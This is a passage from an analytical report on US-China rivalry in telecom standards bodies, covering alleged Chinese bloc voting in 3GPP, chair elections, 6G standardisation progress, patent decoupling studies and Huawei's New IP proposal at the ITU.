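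Companies showed support by putting their names on joint proposals, and accounts of Lisbon and Reno describe late-night bargaining, though people usually describe these meetings as a series of votes. The voting rule still mattered because everyone knew a proposal needed 71% to pass. If Huawei and its supporters, Chinese and foreign, had more than 29% of the votes in Reno, they could have blocked any solution that left out polar codes. Qualcomm's side could probably have blocked a proposal too, which gave both sides a reason to settle.

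### The backlash against Lenovo in 2018

In the spring of 2018, Chinese online media reported that Lenovo had failed to support Huawei's proposal at two meetings in 2016, and blamed Lenovo for the adoption of foreign companies' technology. Many readers saw this as a betrayal. The US government had just barred American companies from supplying ZTE, which probably made the public more likely to treat a technical disagreement as a question of loyalty. If so, decoupling affected how people in China remembered the 2016 decision, though it had no part in the decision itself.

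Huang replied that the debates had been mainly technical and concerned the interests of companies rather than nations, and that outsiders should not politicise them too much. The Chinese business magazine Caixin found that 3GPP's public record supported this account, as did Wang Yanhui, the head of a Chinese phone industry association, who had attended the meetings. Huawei publicly thanked Lenovo for its support in Reno. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, took a more patriotic line and wrote that Chinese companies should stay united and "cannot be played off one another by outsiders".

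ITIF's *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape and How It Impacts U.S. Strategy* (2021) treats Lenovo's change of position as a possible case of vote coordination and reads Liu's words as an admission that China's interests came before Lenovo's. But Liu was trying to calm an angry public about eighteen months later, so the statement is poor evidence of why Lenovo's engineers changed their minds in 2016. The public anger also suggests a lack of coordination, because Chinese critics attacked Lenovo for not voting with Huawei on the data channel.

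Lenovo may have had ordinary reasons for supporting polar codes in Reno. LDPC had already won the large data blocks, so Lenovo could support polar codes for short ones without abandoning its earlier choice, and polar codes do perform well on short blocks. Huawei may also have offered something in return, as companies in standards bodies often do. Pressure from Beijing is also possible. None of the accounts covers what the two companies said to each other after Lisbon or whether any official was involved, so Lenovo's reasons remain unclear.

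Huawei and Lenovo talked and Lenovo then changed sides, so there was some coordination. Whether this was bloc voting depends on why Lenovo switched. Even with support from Lenovo and the other Chinese companies, Huawei did not recover the data channel, so the episode is at most an example of a group bargaining for part of a standard.

The backlash may have mattered more than the decision. A Chinese company that saw what happened to Lenovo might hesitate to oppose Huawei in a later meeting, even if nobody told it how to vote. This would count as bloc voting under the definition used here. It would be very hard to detect, and there is no documented case of it. ITIF says the affair also did considerable harm to Huawei's reputation, which would have made a repeat risky.

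### How far a Chinese bloc could get in a ballot

*Elections and Technical Votes*, 3GPP's published list of its formal ballots, records 146 elections of chairs and vice-chairs between March 2021 and May 2025 and only 17 ballots on anything else. Eleven of the 17 were technical votes, and the other six concerned working agreements that chairs had provisionally declared. Eight of the 17 took place in 2021, one in 2022, four in 2023, four in 2024 and none in the first five months of 2025.

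Sixteen of these ballots were in groups that deal with the core network, services or security, and the remaining entry does not name a group. The radio groups, where the dispute over error correction took place, seem to have settled nearly everything without a formal technical vote. The list of votes starts after Huawei's listing, so it can't be compared with earlier years, but nothing in it suggests that technical votes became more common as relations between the two governments worsened.

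Although 3GPP rarely votes, the size of the Chinese group matters because a company that expects to lose a vote usually gives way beforehand. A group large enough to block proposals can therefore win concessions without a ballot, as may have happened in Reno.

In 2021 ITIF counted 710 members in 3GPP. China's regional partner had 128 of them, and another ten Chinese members had joined through the European partner. Even if every member of the Chinese partner was a Chinese company, that makes 138 members, or 19%. If all 710 had voted, this group would have fallen well short of the roughly 29% needed to block a proposal. There were also few potential allies from countries close to Beijing, as ITIF found three members from Russia, 18 from the Middle East and two from Africa.

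Only members who attend meetings can vote, however, so the Chinese share at a particular meeting may be higher. A company can also raise its share by registering subsidiaries. *Securing Western Leadership in Global 5G Standards and Patents* (Moeller, Vencill et al., 2021), a paper from the American research organisation MITRE, lists this among the tactics of Chinese companies, which set up subsidiaries in several countries to vote through different regional partners. American companies use the same rule, and ITIF found 40 American members registered with the European partner.

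3GPP has since limited the practice. A version of its voting tool released in February 2024 rejects a member's vote if 16 members of the same corporate group have already voted in that ballot, or if eight have already voted through the same regional partner. A company therefore needs memberships in at least two regions to cast 16 votes.

Without the cap, a company with 30 subsidiaries could block a proposal on its own when 100 members vote. The cap limits it to 16 votes, which are enough to block a proposal only if 55 or fewer members vote. A single company can therefore still block proposals in a small or poorly attended group.

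But the voting cap applies to companies under common ownership, and companies in a national bloc can be separately owned. Huawei, ZTE, OPPO and Xiaomi are separate corporate groups, each with its own allowance. Two groups casting 16 votes each against a proposal could defeat it in any ballot with up to 110 votes. A cap by nationality would be hard to devise, because companies may join through a region other than their own, and it would also penalise companies from one country that happened to agree. 3GPP can check who owns a subsidiary far more easily than why two rivals voted the same way.

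### Chinese attendance and chairs

Elections are a better opportunity for a bloc than technical votes, because there are far more elections and the final round needs only a simple majority. Baron and Kanevskaia collected 310,685 records of attendance at 3GPP and the internet body IETF, and identified who had served as chair or vice-chair. For 2014 to 2017, before decoupling began, they compared where attendees lived with where chairs and vice-chairs lived.

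| Where people lived, 2014–2017 | 3GPP attendees | 3GPP chairs | IETF attendees | IETF chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 19% | 8% | 9% | 4% |
| Europe | 34% | 59% | 25% | 30% |
| North America | 24% | 17% | 38% | 61% |

In both bodies, people living in China made up less than half as large a share of chairs as of attendees. North Americans were also under-represented among 3GPP's chairs, and if any region was over-represented, it was Europe. Winzen found a similar pattern in separate IETF data for 2008 to 2017, with American private companies dominant and Chinese participation limited.

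*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, by the same two researchers, extends the comparison to the IEEE's Wi-Fi group, 802.11. There too, Chinese attendance rose while the Chinese share of chairs lagged behind it. Huawei was the exception and, like other large companies, held more chairs than its attendance would predict. It had also become the first company to send the most attendees to all three bodies.

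A large company could get its people elected by mobilising votes or by employing the most experienced candidates. To separate these explanations, Baron and Kanevskaia examined 110 appointments of 3GPP chairs, comparing each person appointed with everyone else who had attended the group in the previous year. Employees of the five biggest participants, including Huawei, were more likely to become chairs. But this advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for each person's experience and technical record, such as attendance and patents.

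The average 3GPP chair had attended 113 of its meetings, compared with 57 for the average attendee. In the IETF, where participants are supposed to speak only for themselves, working for a leading company still helped after the same adjustment. The research centre behind the study had received money from Qualcomm and Intel, neither of which has an obvious reason to play down Chinese influence.

The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) likewise concluded that Chinese representation in standards bodies was far from disproportionate. These findings are now several years old, and the Chinese share of the chairs has probably grown since. After its 2025 elections, 3GPP published a list of all 18 chairs and their employers. Members filled 17 of these posts that year, and the remaining chair was already in office.

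| Home of parent company | Chairs | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| China | 6 | Huawei (2), China Mobile (2, one at its design institute), Tencent, Motorola Mobility |
| United States | 5 | InterDigital (2), Apple, Intel, Qualcomm |
| Europe | 4 | Deutsche Telekom, Ericsson, IDEMIA, Nokia |
| South Korea | 3 | Samsung (3) |

Motorola Mobility is an American business that Lenovo owns. Without it, Chinese companies hold five chairs, the same number as American companies. Jacob John, who holds the Motorola Mobility chair, won a record sixth term, probably more because of his personal standing than because of Lenovo. Chinese companies also supply 14 of the 38 vice-chairs and hold at least one post in 15 of the 18 groups.

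This is a larger presence than the 2014 to 2017 figures suggest, but the two counts are not directly comparable. Baron and Kanevskaia counted by place of residence, so a Huawei engineer living in Germany would have counted as European. Counting the same people by employer gives a higher Chinese figure.

The 2025 list also shows that the export controls did little to keep Huawei out of office. Six years after the company was added to the US Entity List, its employees chair the plenary on core networks and terminals and the working group on network management. If Chinese members still make up about a fifth of the total, Huawei's candidates would have needed many foreign votes to win contested elections. That share may have grown, though, and because ballots for chairs are secret, outsiders can't tell which companies voted together.

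### How often 3GPP accepts Chinese proposals

3GPP approved a slightly smaller share of Huawei's 5G contributions than of its main competitors', whereas a bloc able to force its proposals through should have an unusually high approval rate. ITIF reports that in 2019 the patent analytics company IPlytics counted 19,473 contributions to 5G from Huawei, of which 3GPP had approved 30%. Ericsson had submitted 15,072 and had 34% approved, while Qualcomm and Nokia each had 33% approved. Huawei still had more approved contributions than Ericsson, roughly 5,800 against 5,100, because it submitted more.

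Moeller and colleagues also found that Huawei's rate was lower than those of Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm, and concluded that 3GPP was "fairly resistant to country and company influence". Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because the rest of their paper calls for a much stronger American response to China. They think Huawei relies on volume, and that its many proposals and patents create an impression of leadership that may attract support.

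Chinese government payments may partly explain the volume of proposals. Moeller and colleagues write that local and state authorities reward employees at each stage, from submitting a technical proposal to getting it adopted. A reward for submission would encourage weaker proposals and lower the approval rate, even without bloc voting. Approval rates are also a crude measure, since a one-sentence correction can count as much as a new radio feature.

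Schott and Schaefer (2023) ran the most careful test, a regression study titled *Acceptance of Chinese latecomers' technological contributions in international ICT standardization*. They estimated how the chance that 3GPP accepts a contribution varies with the contributors' country of origin, experience and partners. Contributions from Chinese latecomers were significantly less likely to be accepted than those from established companies in industrialised countries.

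Experience was closely associated with success, about equally for Chinese and other organisations. Chinese organisations gained more from working with partners in established regions than those partners gained from working with them, although the researchers say further work is needed to establish cause and effect. If Chinese companies do better with foreign partners, an exclusively national bloc would be a poor strategy for them in routine work.

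Chinese companies' proposals may be accepted less often because they are weaker, because the companies have fewer contacts, or because of some prejudice against them, and the study does not show which. Averages also cannot rule out a bloc that acts only occasionally. Chinese companies could have many routine proposals rejected and still support the same side on the few decisions worth a great deal of money, such as the choice of a 5G code. Testing this would require comparing each company's position on those decisions with the one its own products and patents would predict, which none of these studies does.

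### What American companies reported

American competitors attend the same meetings and have reason to complain, so their testimony is useful. In 2021 Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency, to study Chinese influence in standards bodies, and the agency invited comments. Feldgoise and Sheehan (2021), in *How U.S. Businesses View China's Growing Influence in Tech Standards*, reviewed the comments of 15 relevant private-sector organisations in the United States, mostly industry associations.

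Three of the 15 said that Chinese participants were unfairly influencing procedures, but only one of them described a specific incident. Ten complained that the American exemption from export controls for standards work was too narrow. However, more than half believed that China's political system pushes its companies to take part more than the market alone would, for instance through subsidies for submitting proposals. Twelve wanted Washington to subsidise American participation. Four favoured American intervention to change the rules of the standards bodies, and three explicitly opposed it.

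Fifteen comments are a small sample, and some associations may have kept quiet because their members sell in China. The comments also covered standards bodies in general. The Telecommunications Industry Association did not think misconduct was widespread, but it singled out the ITU as the body to watch because governments vote there. Even so, the comments give little support to the idea of a regular Chinese voting bloc.

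Moeller and colleagues make the more serious accusations that Chinese companies have threatened the businesses of board nominees to win leadership posts, pressed working groups to accept Chinese co-authors, and used their numbers in meetings to remove items that did not suit China. They do not name a meeting, company or date for any of these, and they add that standards bodies have pushed back. ITIF takes the risk of coordinated voting seriously but judged such conflicts to be relatively rare in 3GPP, and it warned the United States and its allies against copying the tactic.

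### The allegation of planted weaknesses

Some critics of Huawei also claim that China has deliberately put security weaknesses into 5G infrastructure. Niels ten Oever, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, found no firm evidence of this in three studies of telecommunications standards with Christoph Becker, Riccardo Nanni and Maxigas. He summarised the studies for the Public Interest Technology Group (PITG) in August 2024. They did find that European and North American governments had used standardisation to build surveillance capabilities into telecommunications networks. Attackers have reportedly since exploited these capabilities in American networks.

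The lack of evidence against China does not rule out a deliberate weakness, since a well-hidden one would look like an ordinary mistake. But a weakness would be difficult to hide in a shared standard, because engineers from rival companies read the text before they approve it and must then build products from it. One supplier's equipment could still contain weaknesses even if the standard has none, and other companies cannot inspect that equipment in the same way.

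Ten Oever and colleagues also found that known weaknesses in the standards often went unrepaired for years and that participants had blocked or ignored even simple fixes. Ten Oever suggests that this may serve Western intelligence agencies, which benefit from the weaknesses. Another possible explanation is that a fix needs the agreement of companies that would have to pay to change equipment already in use.

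## One mobile standard after the sanctions: from 5G to 6G

The companies that argued over error correction in 2016 went on to build 5G from one set of specifications, and since 2023 they have been preparing 6G together. Earlier generations of mobile networks had several standards. In the first, analogue generation, France, Germany, Britain and Scandinavia all used different ones. For the second, Europe settled on GSM while American operators adopted several rival systems. For the third, China introduced its own standard, TD-SCDMA, which no other country adopted. Mallinson (2022), in *Global standard setting at 3GPP endangered with Russia’s invasion of Ukraine*, estimates that the industry took thirty years to reach a single standard, which came with the fourth generation.

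China gained little from having its own 3G standard, TD-SCDMA. It underperformed, according to Rethink Research's *Ericsson CEO fears west will lose out in a geopolitical standards split* (2021), which pushed China Mobile to move quickly to 4G. The company still favoured a 4G variant in which phones and masts take turns transmitting on the same frequency, but it was part of the common standard, and operators around the world now use it.

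### Forecasts of a split

The Huawei listing revived fears of a return to rival systems. In 2020 Guo Ping, one of Huawei's rotating chief executives, warned that, if fragmentation went further, the whole industry "would pay a terrible price". Börje Ekholm, chief executive of the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson, said in August 2021 that in a divided technology world two ecosystems would compete, and that the Chinese one would be formidable.

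In 2021, Sihan Bo Chen, who ran the Greater China office of the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, thought a geographic split in standards unlikely. Chen noted that Chinese participation in telecoms standards had kept growing despite the tension between the two governments (*5G global standards won't split despite scrutiny of Chinese telecoms gear makers*, South China Morning Post, 2021). The GSMA has Chinese and Western operators among its members, so its officials had reason to be reassuring.

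Chen's forecast has held up so far. None of 3GPP's seven regional partners has left, and all of them have agreed to write the 6G specifications there. Ekholm's forecast is harder to judge, because it was conditional and much of it concerned whether Western companies could match research spending in Asia, particularly in China. A common standard does not settle that question. The market for network equipment also divided, though the specifications stayed common.

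In March 2022, Mallinson worried about a different cause of a split. Ericsson and Nokia were pulling out of Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, while Huawei had apparently not decided whether to follow. He asked how long companies that condemned the war would write standards with competitors still selling there. Four years later, they were still writing standards together. Olbrich's *6G in Dalian*, a delegate's notes on 3GPP's May 2026 meetings, lists Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei among the backers of a proposal on how 6G base stations should connect to the core network.

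### How the 6G work began

In December 2023, on 3GPP's 25th anniversary, its seven regional partners, including those in China and the United States, announced that it would develop 6G (3GPP, 2023). Such an announcement is easy to make, and a partner could have signed it while preparing an alternative. The companies' later actions are better evidence of their commitment to a single standard.

A year later, in Madrid, 3GPP approved its first study of 6G radio, based on a proposal co-signed by more than fifty companies. The study's purpose is to choose a candidate set of minimum performance requirements for 3GPP to pass to the ITU (3GPP, 2024). The ITU had already adopted a framework for 6G, which it calls IMT-2030, and will assess the technologies that others submit. 3GPP may not be the only applicant, since a country that wanted a separate 6G could in principle submit its own technology.

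3GPP works in numbered releases. Release 20 contains the 6G studies and Release 21 will contain the first specifications, as IEEE ComSoc's *ITU-R WP5D IMT 2030 Submission & Evaluation Guidelines* explains. Technical studies were due to start in June 2025. By December, the main radio study was 12% complete, according to a draft of 3GPP's *Status Report to TSG* (2025).

The plenary meetings in Singapore in June 2026 drew more than 590 delegates. By then 14 separate 6G studies were under way, as IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026) reports, and members approved the first of the radio studies to finish, on where operators will use 6G and what it must be able to do. They also agreed on a timetable, which Qualcomm (2026) sets out:

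- March 2027: approval of the work item that fixes the scope of 6G radio.
- September 2028: a freeze on the functions of the physical layer, the part that deals with the radio signal itself.
- December 2028: a freeze on the design of the protocols.
- March 2029: a freeze on the machine-readable message formats, which completes the first version of 6G.

The 6G schedule is tight. Microwave Journal's *First 6G RAN Study Approved* (2026) lists the main radio study for final approval one plenary after the scope is due, so members may have to settle the scope before they formally finish the study.

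The three plenary groups that approve the work have chairs from South Korean, American and Chinese companies. Younsun Kim of Samsung chairs the radio group, Puneet Jain of Intel chairs the group responsible for the overall system (ATIS (2026)), and a Huawei employee chairs the group on core networks and terminals. Kim succeeded Wanshi Chen, who now works for Apple. Staff of Huawei, China Mobile, KT of South Korea, Deutsche Telekom and Docomo jointly wrote GSMA's *6G Progress Report* (2026), which explains 3GPP's progress to operators.

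Attendance has not collapsed either. More than 1,500 people came to the radio working groups in Bengaluru in August 2025, according to TelecomTV's *Running towards Rel-19 freeze* (2025). The venues are stronger evidence that 3GPP has held together. In 2024 BIS reported reluctance to meet in the United States, but 3GPP met in Baltimore in December 2025 and in Dalian, China, in May 2026. Its 2026 calendar ends with a plenary in Boston. The venues don't show whether every delegate got a visa or whether every employer agreed to pay for the trip.

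### The same codes again

In February 2026 the radio working group discussed error correction for 6G in Gothenburg, where it had failed to choose a 5G code in August 2016. There was no contest this time, because the study starts from 5G's LDPC and polar codes and covers only the extensions that 6G needs. ZTE moderated the discussion and drafted 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026), which sets out the companies' proposals.

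Most of the argument was about a possible third base graph for LDPC. A base graph is a small template from which the transmitter and receiver generate all the parity rules for a block, and 5G has two. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chipmaker, expects 6G to need two to four times 5G's peak data rate, and a new base graph might let decoders reach that rate with fewer passes over each block. Ericsson pointed out that an extra decoder takes up chip area. Lenovo wanted any extension to reuse as much 5G hardware as possible.

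The group compares designs by the number of decoding steps they take per bit. It multiplies the number of decoding passes by the number of ones in the parity-check matrix, which records which bits each rule covers, and divides by the block size. For example, a design that needs 10 passes over a matrix with 40,000 ones to recover a block of 8,000 bits takes 50 steps per bit. A rival design that reaches the same error rate in 40 steps per bit needs less computation.

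Members had also agreed to enter their draft templates in a spreadsheet so that rivals could test them under the same conditions. Fourteen companies and institutes, including Huawei, Apple, Samsung and Vodafone, also discussed comparing chip area. Huawei, which had opposed LDPC in 2016, now proposed ways to measure improvements to it.

By the Dalian meetings in May, supporters of a third template included the American companies Verizon, T-Mobile, Apple, Qualcomm and Meta, the Chinese companies China Mobile, China Telecom and ZTE, and Samsung and MediaTek. They were studying data rates of roughly 3 to 14 gigabits per second on a single carrier. The group had still not decided whether to standardise the template. Olbrich's notes are personal, not an official record, but they show American and Chinese companies backing the same proposal in a field that Washington and Beijing each describe as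 a race.

Other lists in the notes lean more towards one country. Six of the twelve backers of a proposal on AI agents in the network were Chinese, alongside Indian and Italian companies and a South Korean university. Google and the American cable company Charter were among those pressing for a more cloud-like link between base stations and the core network, and Olbrich names no Chinese company among the supporters. Qualcomm was on both sides of that question. Companies seem to have chosen positions more by what they sell than by nationality, though the lists don't include their reasons.

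Montojo (2026) writes in *Building the 6G standard* that 3GPP has already made 5G technologies the foundation of the 6G radio interface. Montojo heads technical standards at Qualcomm, which has an interest in continuity because it holds patents on the existing technology. But the decision also leaves less room for a separate Chinese or American system. If either side left 3GPP now, it would have to abandon the shared foundation, or build on it and still need the other side's patents.

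### Madrid without an agreement

The hardest dispute in 6G so far concerns how operators move to it from 5G. Operators own large 5G networks and will run both generations for years, so they want to know how much of their 5G equipment and spectrum 6G can use. One solution, multi-RAT spectrum sharing (MRSS), lets 5G and 6G phones use the same frequencies at the same time, with the network dividing capacity between them as demand changes.

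The Singapore meeting was supposed to narrow the options, but Kim told the plenaries that "no decisions were possible". Vodafone warned that a decision in September would only work if members stopped postponing the choices that affect hardware. *El 6G se atasca por la falta de acuerdo* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that the September plenary in Madrid also failed to agree and postponed the decision until the Boston meeting of 7 to 10 December, leaving several alternatives open. The European manufacturers and Huawei were on opposite sides. For now, the delay does not affect the commercial launch, which the industry expects around 2030.

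The dispute over reusing old networks is between European and Chinese equipment makers, which compete for the same operators. American policy may have sharpened it by closing some markets to Huawei, but it would probably have arisen anyway, because the choice determines whose existing products keep their value. It also resembles the 2016 deadlock over error correction.

The usual way out of such a deadlock is to standardise several options, which keeps everyone in the process but makes the standard more complicated. Olbrich thinks 5G suffered from too many options and that 3GPP has been trying to avoid this in 6G. The operators' alliance NGMN also wants to avoid it. Its *Updated Key Messages 6G Architecture and Migration Options* (2026), published for the Madrid meeting, asks 3GPP to choose one primary path early, with spectrum sharing as the baseline, to "limit fragmentation". By fragmentation,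 NGMN means a standard with so many permitted variants that phones and networks have to support several. NGMN repeated the request before the Boston meeting, as C114's *NGMN定调：MRSS是5G向6G演进的首选方案* (2026) reports.

### Why the companies stayed

Designing a chip for a mobile standard is expensive, and a single standard spreads that cost over more devices. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a modem chip costs $2 billion to design and test and $20 to make. If splitting the standard halved the number of chips each maker sold, the design and testing cost per chip would double.

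| Chipmaker | Chips sold | Design cost per chip | Total cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, one standard | 200 million | $10 | $30 |
| Large, half the market | 100 million | $20 | $40 |
| Small, one standard | 40 million | $50 | $70 |
| Small, half the market | 20 million | $100 | $120 |

The large maker's cost rises by a third and the small maker's by about 70%, so a split would favour companies that are already big. The large maker could design a second chip and keep selling in both markets, but it would then spread $4 billion in design costs over 200 million chips, and each chip would again cost $40. If it could reuse half of the first design, each chip would cost $35. The penalty therefore depends on how different the two standards are and on the size of each market. A company with access to all of China could bear it better than one confined to a small country.

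A split would also affect travellers, whose phones work abroad because foreign networks follow the same specification. With two standards, a traveller's phone would need to support both. Base station makers could no longer sell one product range in countries that buy from both sides. These countries matter because Chinese and Western suppliers can both sell there, even where each has lost access to the other's home market.

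Patents are another reason to stay. The owner of a standard-essential patent can collect royalties even from competitors it is not allowed to supply. Mallinson points out that a company under American sanctions still owes royalties if it makes a 5G product, even when it can't buy the chips or machines it wants. Likewise, if a government bans Huawei's base stations, phones and base stations from other makers still use any essential patents Huawei owns, because they follow the same standard.

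Two standards would leave each owner with patents that apply in only part of the world. A country whose companies pay more royalties than they receive might accept this, and it has a reason to develop its own system to avoid foreign royalties. China has less reason to do so now than when it developed TD-SCDMA, because its companies own far more of the relevant patents. Mallinson, an industry consultant and expert witness, favours strong royalties, but this part of the argument does not depend on how high royalties should be.

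A rival body would also have to replace a great deal of work. By the end of 2021, companies had submitted more than 1.4 million contributions to 3GPP's standards and declared over 60,000 patent families potentially essential to 2G through 5G. Anyone can read and copy the published specifications, but doing so does not give them a licence to the patents. The patent owners promised reasonable terms for the existing standards, and those promises may not extend to a rival's.

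Montojo told the trade press that every company taking part in 3GPP was a "full believer in the value of having a single, global standard". Participants can be expected to say so, but Qualcomm, Ericsson and Huawei all have incentives to keep a single standard, and it would take strong political pressure to outweigh them.

These incentives work only if governments let companies act on them. According to Mallinson, American licences for standards work kept Entity List companies and American ones in the same process after 2019.

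### What did divide

From around 2019 various countries banned Huawei's network equipment, and operators there began to remove it. The bans are compatible with a common standard because the standard defines how equipment must behave but not who makes it. When an operator replaces Huawei's base stations with Ericsson's, its customers can keep their phones because the new base stations follow the same standard. The shared standard therefore made it cheaper to exclude a supplier.

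Research collaboration also shrank. *Geopolitical Fragmentation and the Geography of 5G Innovation* (Koski, 2026), a working paper from the Finnish institute ETLA, covers 106,117 patent applications in core 5G technologies that 47 leading companies filed between 2010 and 2023. About 8.5% of them named inventors in both the United States and China, and 2.5% named inventors in both Europe and China.

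The effect of political tension is hard to separate from everything else that changed over those years. Koski first measured how much each company had mixed Chinese and Western inventors in 2010 and 2011, long before the sanctions. A patent with half Chinese and half American inventors scored highest, and one with inventors from a single country scored zero. She then measured how much such collaboration declined each year among companies outside the 47. If the wider decline affected companies through their earlier habits, those that had mixed inventors most should have changed most. Koski multiplied the two measures to test this, controlling for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected all of them equally in a given year.

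When the combined measure rose by one standard deviation, a patent became 2.1 percentage points less likely to have inventors in both the United States and China, a fall of about a quarter. The effect on European-Chinese teams was small and not statistically significant. Chinese companies changed the most consistently. They had fewer mixed teams, a smaller share of inventors from the other side and less variety in where inventors lived. Companies from elsewhere in Asia showed the same pattern more weakly. Koski found no significant change for American companies on any of the three measures.

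Before 2018, companies that had collaborated more did not follow a different trend from the others, which supports her reading that the political rivalry caused the decline. But she measures fragmentation by the fall in collaboration, so her measure cannot separate the effect of the Entity List from other causes. The effect on mixed teams was strongest between 2020 and 2022, when closed borders would also have hurt companies with teams on different continents the most.

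Formal partnerships between Chinese and Western companies were always rare. Their jointly owned patents never reached 2% of the total, and that share was already falling after the mid-2010s. Most mixed teams must therefore have worked inside one company with laboratories in several countries. A decline in mixed teams at Chinese companies may largely mean that they hired fewer people abroad, rather than that rival companies ended joint projects.

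Cao, de Nicola and colleagues studied the sanctions more directly in *Technological Decoupling?* (2024), a World Bank working paper. They identified 182 Entity List companies in a worldwide patent database and matched listed companies with Chinese companies that were not on the list but were in the same sector and had a similar patent history. They then compared how the two groups changed after the listing. The main estimates cover companies that Washington added to the list between 2013 and 2019.

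Listed companies applied for 9.9% fewer patents than they would have if they had followed the matched group. The fall was 14.0% when each patent was weighted by its citations in the first three years relative to similar patents. The two groups had moved in parallel before the listing, which makes the comparison more credible. All of the decline came from companies that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. After the listing, the listed companies had fewer American collaborators per patent and more from East Asia's advanced economies.

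Companies with large patent holdings, almost certainly including Huawei, lost less of their overall output than others, but their international applications fell about as much. After Washington sanctioned companies in a field, American companies in that field with earlier Chinese collaborators also filed fewer patents, as did Chinese companies that had American collaborators but were not sanctioned themselves.

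The World Bank study covers many industries, including aerospace and supercomputers, so its percentages are not estimates for mobile technology. Neither study measured contributions to standards. Together they suggest that decoupling harmed the research that precedes a standard more than the committee that writes it. Companies can invent separately and still bring the results to 3GPP. 3GPP may even matter more now, because it is one of the few places where engineers from both sides see each other's ideas early.

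### Pressures on the arrangement

The economic case for one standard weakens as markets close. If Chinese suppliers can't sell in the West and Western suppliers lose the Chinese market, fewer products benefit from the shared specification, and the case depends more on roaming and royalties. Both sides would still want to sell in third countries, where operators can choose their suppliers and would have good reason to refuse a system that worked with only one group of them.

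Tomás (2026), in *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says*, reports that the telecoms analyst Téral expects 6G to be an evolution of 5G but sees unresolved disputes over which frequencies it should use and how the network should be built. Different frequencies would not by themselves create separate standards, since one specification can cover many bands, but phones would need more radio parts to work everywhere. Disagreement over the network's structure, including where AI functions belong, is more serious because a separate design could spread to equipment and software that operators keep for decades.

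The question of a split may come up next in the core network. IEEE ComSoc's *NGMN Addresses Multi-RAT Spectrum Sharing Ahead of 3GPP RAN#114 Meeting* describes operators weighing whether to evolve the 5G core, which would preserve their existing tools, or adopt a cleaner design without its accumulated complexity. If core networks diverged, phones from different countries could still use the same radio signal, so a split there would be harder to notice and easier for governments to tolerate.

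The American exemption for standards work is another weak point, because it is still an interim rule that BIS could narrow without consulting 3GPP. The 2019 disruption came when the main 5G specifications already existed, but a similar one before March 2029 would interrupt work on 6G before members had settled most of the design.

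## The International Telecommunication Union: New IP, facial recognition and contested elections

Companies kept 3GPP together because each had money to lose from a split. At the ITU, governments hold the votes, and most have no equipment makers to protect or patents to license. In September 2019, four months after the Huawei listing, the company joined China Mobile, China Unicom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology in asking the ITU's advisory group on standards to start designing a successor to the Internet Protocol (IP), called New IP. The proposal was more ambitious than any Huawei had made to 3GPP.

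The idea predated the listing. An ITU focus group on the networks of 2030, chaired by Richard Li of Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm, had been studying similar designs since July 2018.

### What New IP would have changed

The Internet Protocol governs how data passes from one network to another. The sender's computer splits a message into packets and gives each one a header with its own address and the recipient's. Each router reads the destination address, passes the packet to another router closer to that destination and does not track it afterwards. The network does not guarantee speed or delivery. The computers at the two ends detect and resend missing packets, and they also do most of the encryption. Because the network in the middle does so little, anyone can launch a new service without asking operators to change anything.

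New IP would have given the network more to do. Li and colleagues described the packet format in *New IP: A Data Packet Framework to Evolve the Internet* (2020), and Huawei's presentations at the ITU added a set of security functions. The main changes were these:

- Addresses could vary in length, and could identify a service or a piece of content as well as a machine. The header in IPv6, the newest version of IP, takes 40 bytes, so a sensor reporting a ten-byte reading sends four times as much header as data. A short address would save much of that on a factory's own network.
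- A packet could carry a "contract", a set of instructions to every router on its way. Suppose a command to a robot arm must arrive within 10 milliseconds and has used up 7 of them after three routers. The fourth router could see that 3 remained and send the command ahead of somebody's film.
- The sender could mark some parts of a packet as more important than others. A congested router could then drop the fine detail of a picture and deliver the rest, where today it drops the whole packet.
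- The network itself would check that a packet really came from the address it gave.

Huawei argued that satellites, sensors and factories were each developing their own kind of network, and that holographic calls and remote surgery would need guarantees IP could not provide. It wanted the ITU to design a replacement for IP from the top down. Engineers had instead built the internet's existing protocols piece by piece, and operators adopted the ones they found useful.

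Routers that can identify a packet's purpose and sender also make a network easier to control. In March 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that New IP's design included a command that would let a central point in the network cut off traffic to or from a particular address. Huawei replied that New IP met technical needs and had no controls built into it.

Such a command has a legitimate use. When thousands of hijacked computers flood a website with traffic, the victim wants to tell the network to stop them. *Accountable Internet Protocol* (2008), by Andersen and colleagues, a mostly American team, had proposed a shut-off message that the victim would send for this purpose. If an operator or a ministry could send the message instead, it could use the same mechanism to take a newspaper offline.

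### Who opposed it, and what became of it

The IETF, which maintains the Internet Protocol, responded to the ITU in March 2020. Its leaders saw no evidence that existing protocols could not evolve to meet the needs Huawei described, and warned that a second set would duplicate work and damage interoperability. Their technical case was good. An IETF group had been working on guaranteed delivery times since 2015, and the IETF had long had a way to compress IPv6 headers to a few bytes for small sensors. Networks running New IP would also have needed gateways to communicate with the rest of the internet. These gateways would have had to open and rewrite packets, adding cost and creating a point where somebody could interfere with them.

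Hascall Sharp and Olaf Kolkman made similar arguments at greater length for the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, in *An Analysis of the "New IP" Proposal to the ITU-T* (2020). The registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East also objected, as did the American, British and Swedish governments. The technical organisations had an interest in keeping the ITU out of their field, but anyone could check their point about duplication against the IETF's existing work.

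Huawei and its partners could not overcome this opposition, because the ITU can approve standards with regulatory or policy implications only if no delegation at the approving meeting objects. By the end of 2020 the discussions had produced no agreement to proceed, and New IP never became a Recommendation or even a work programme.

Parts of New IP reappeared when Chinese participants proposed that the ITU work on "future vertical communication networks", which would serve particular industries and had several of the same aims. In June 2022, at an ITU development conference in Kigali, China promoted "IPv6+", which the news site Euractiv described as a rebranding of New IP for developing countries.

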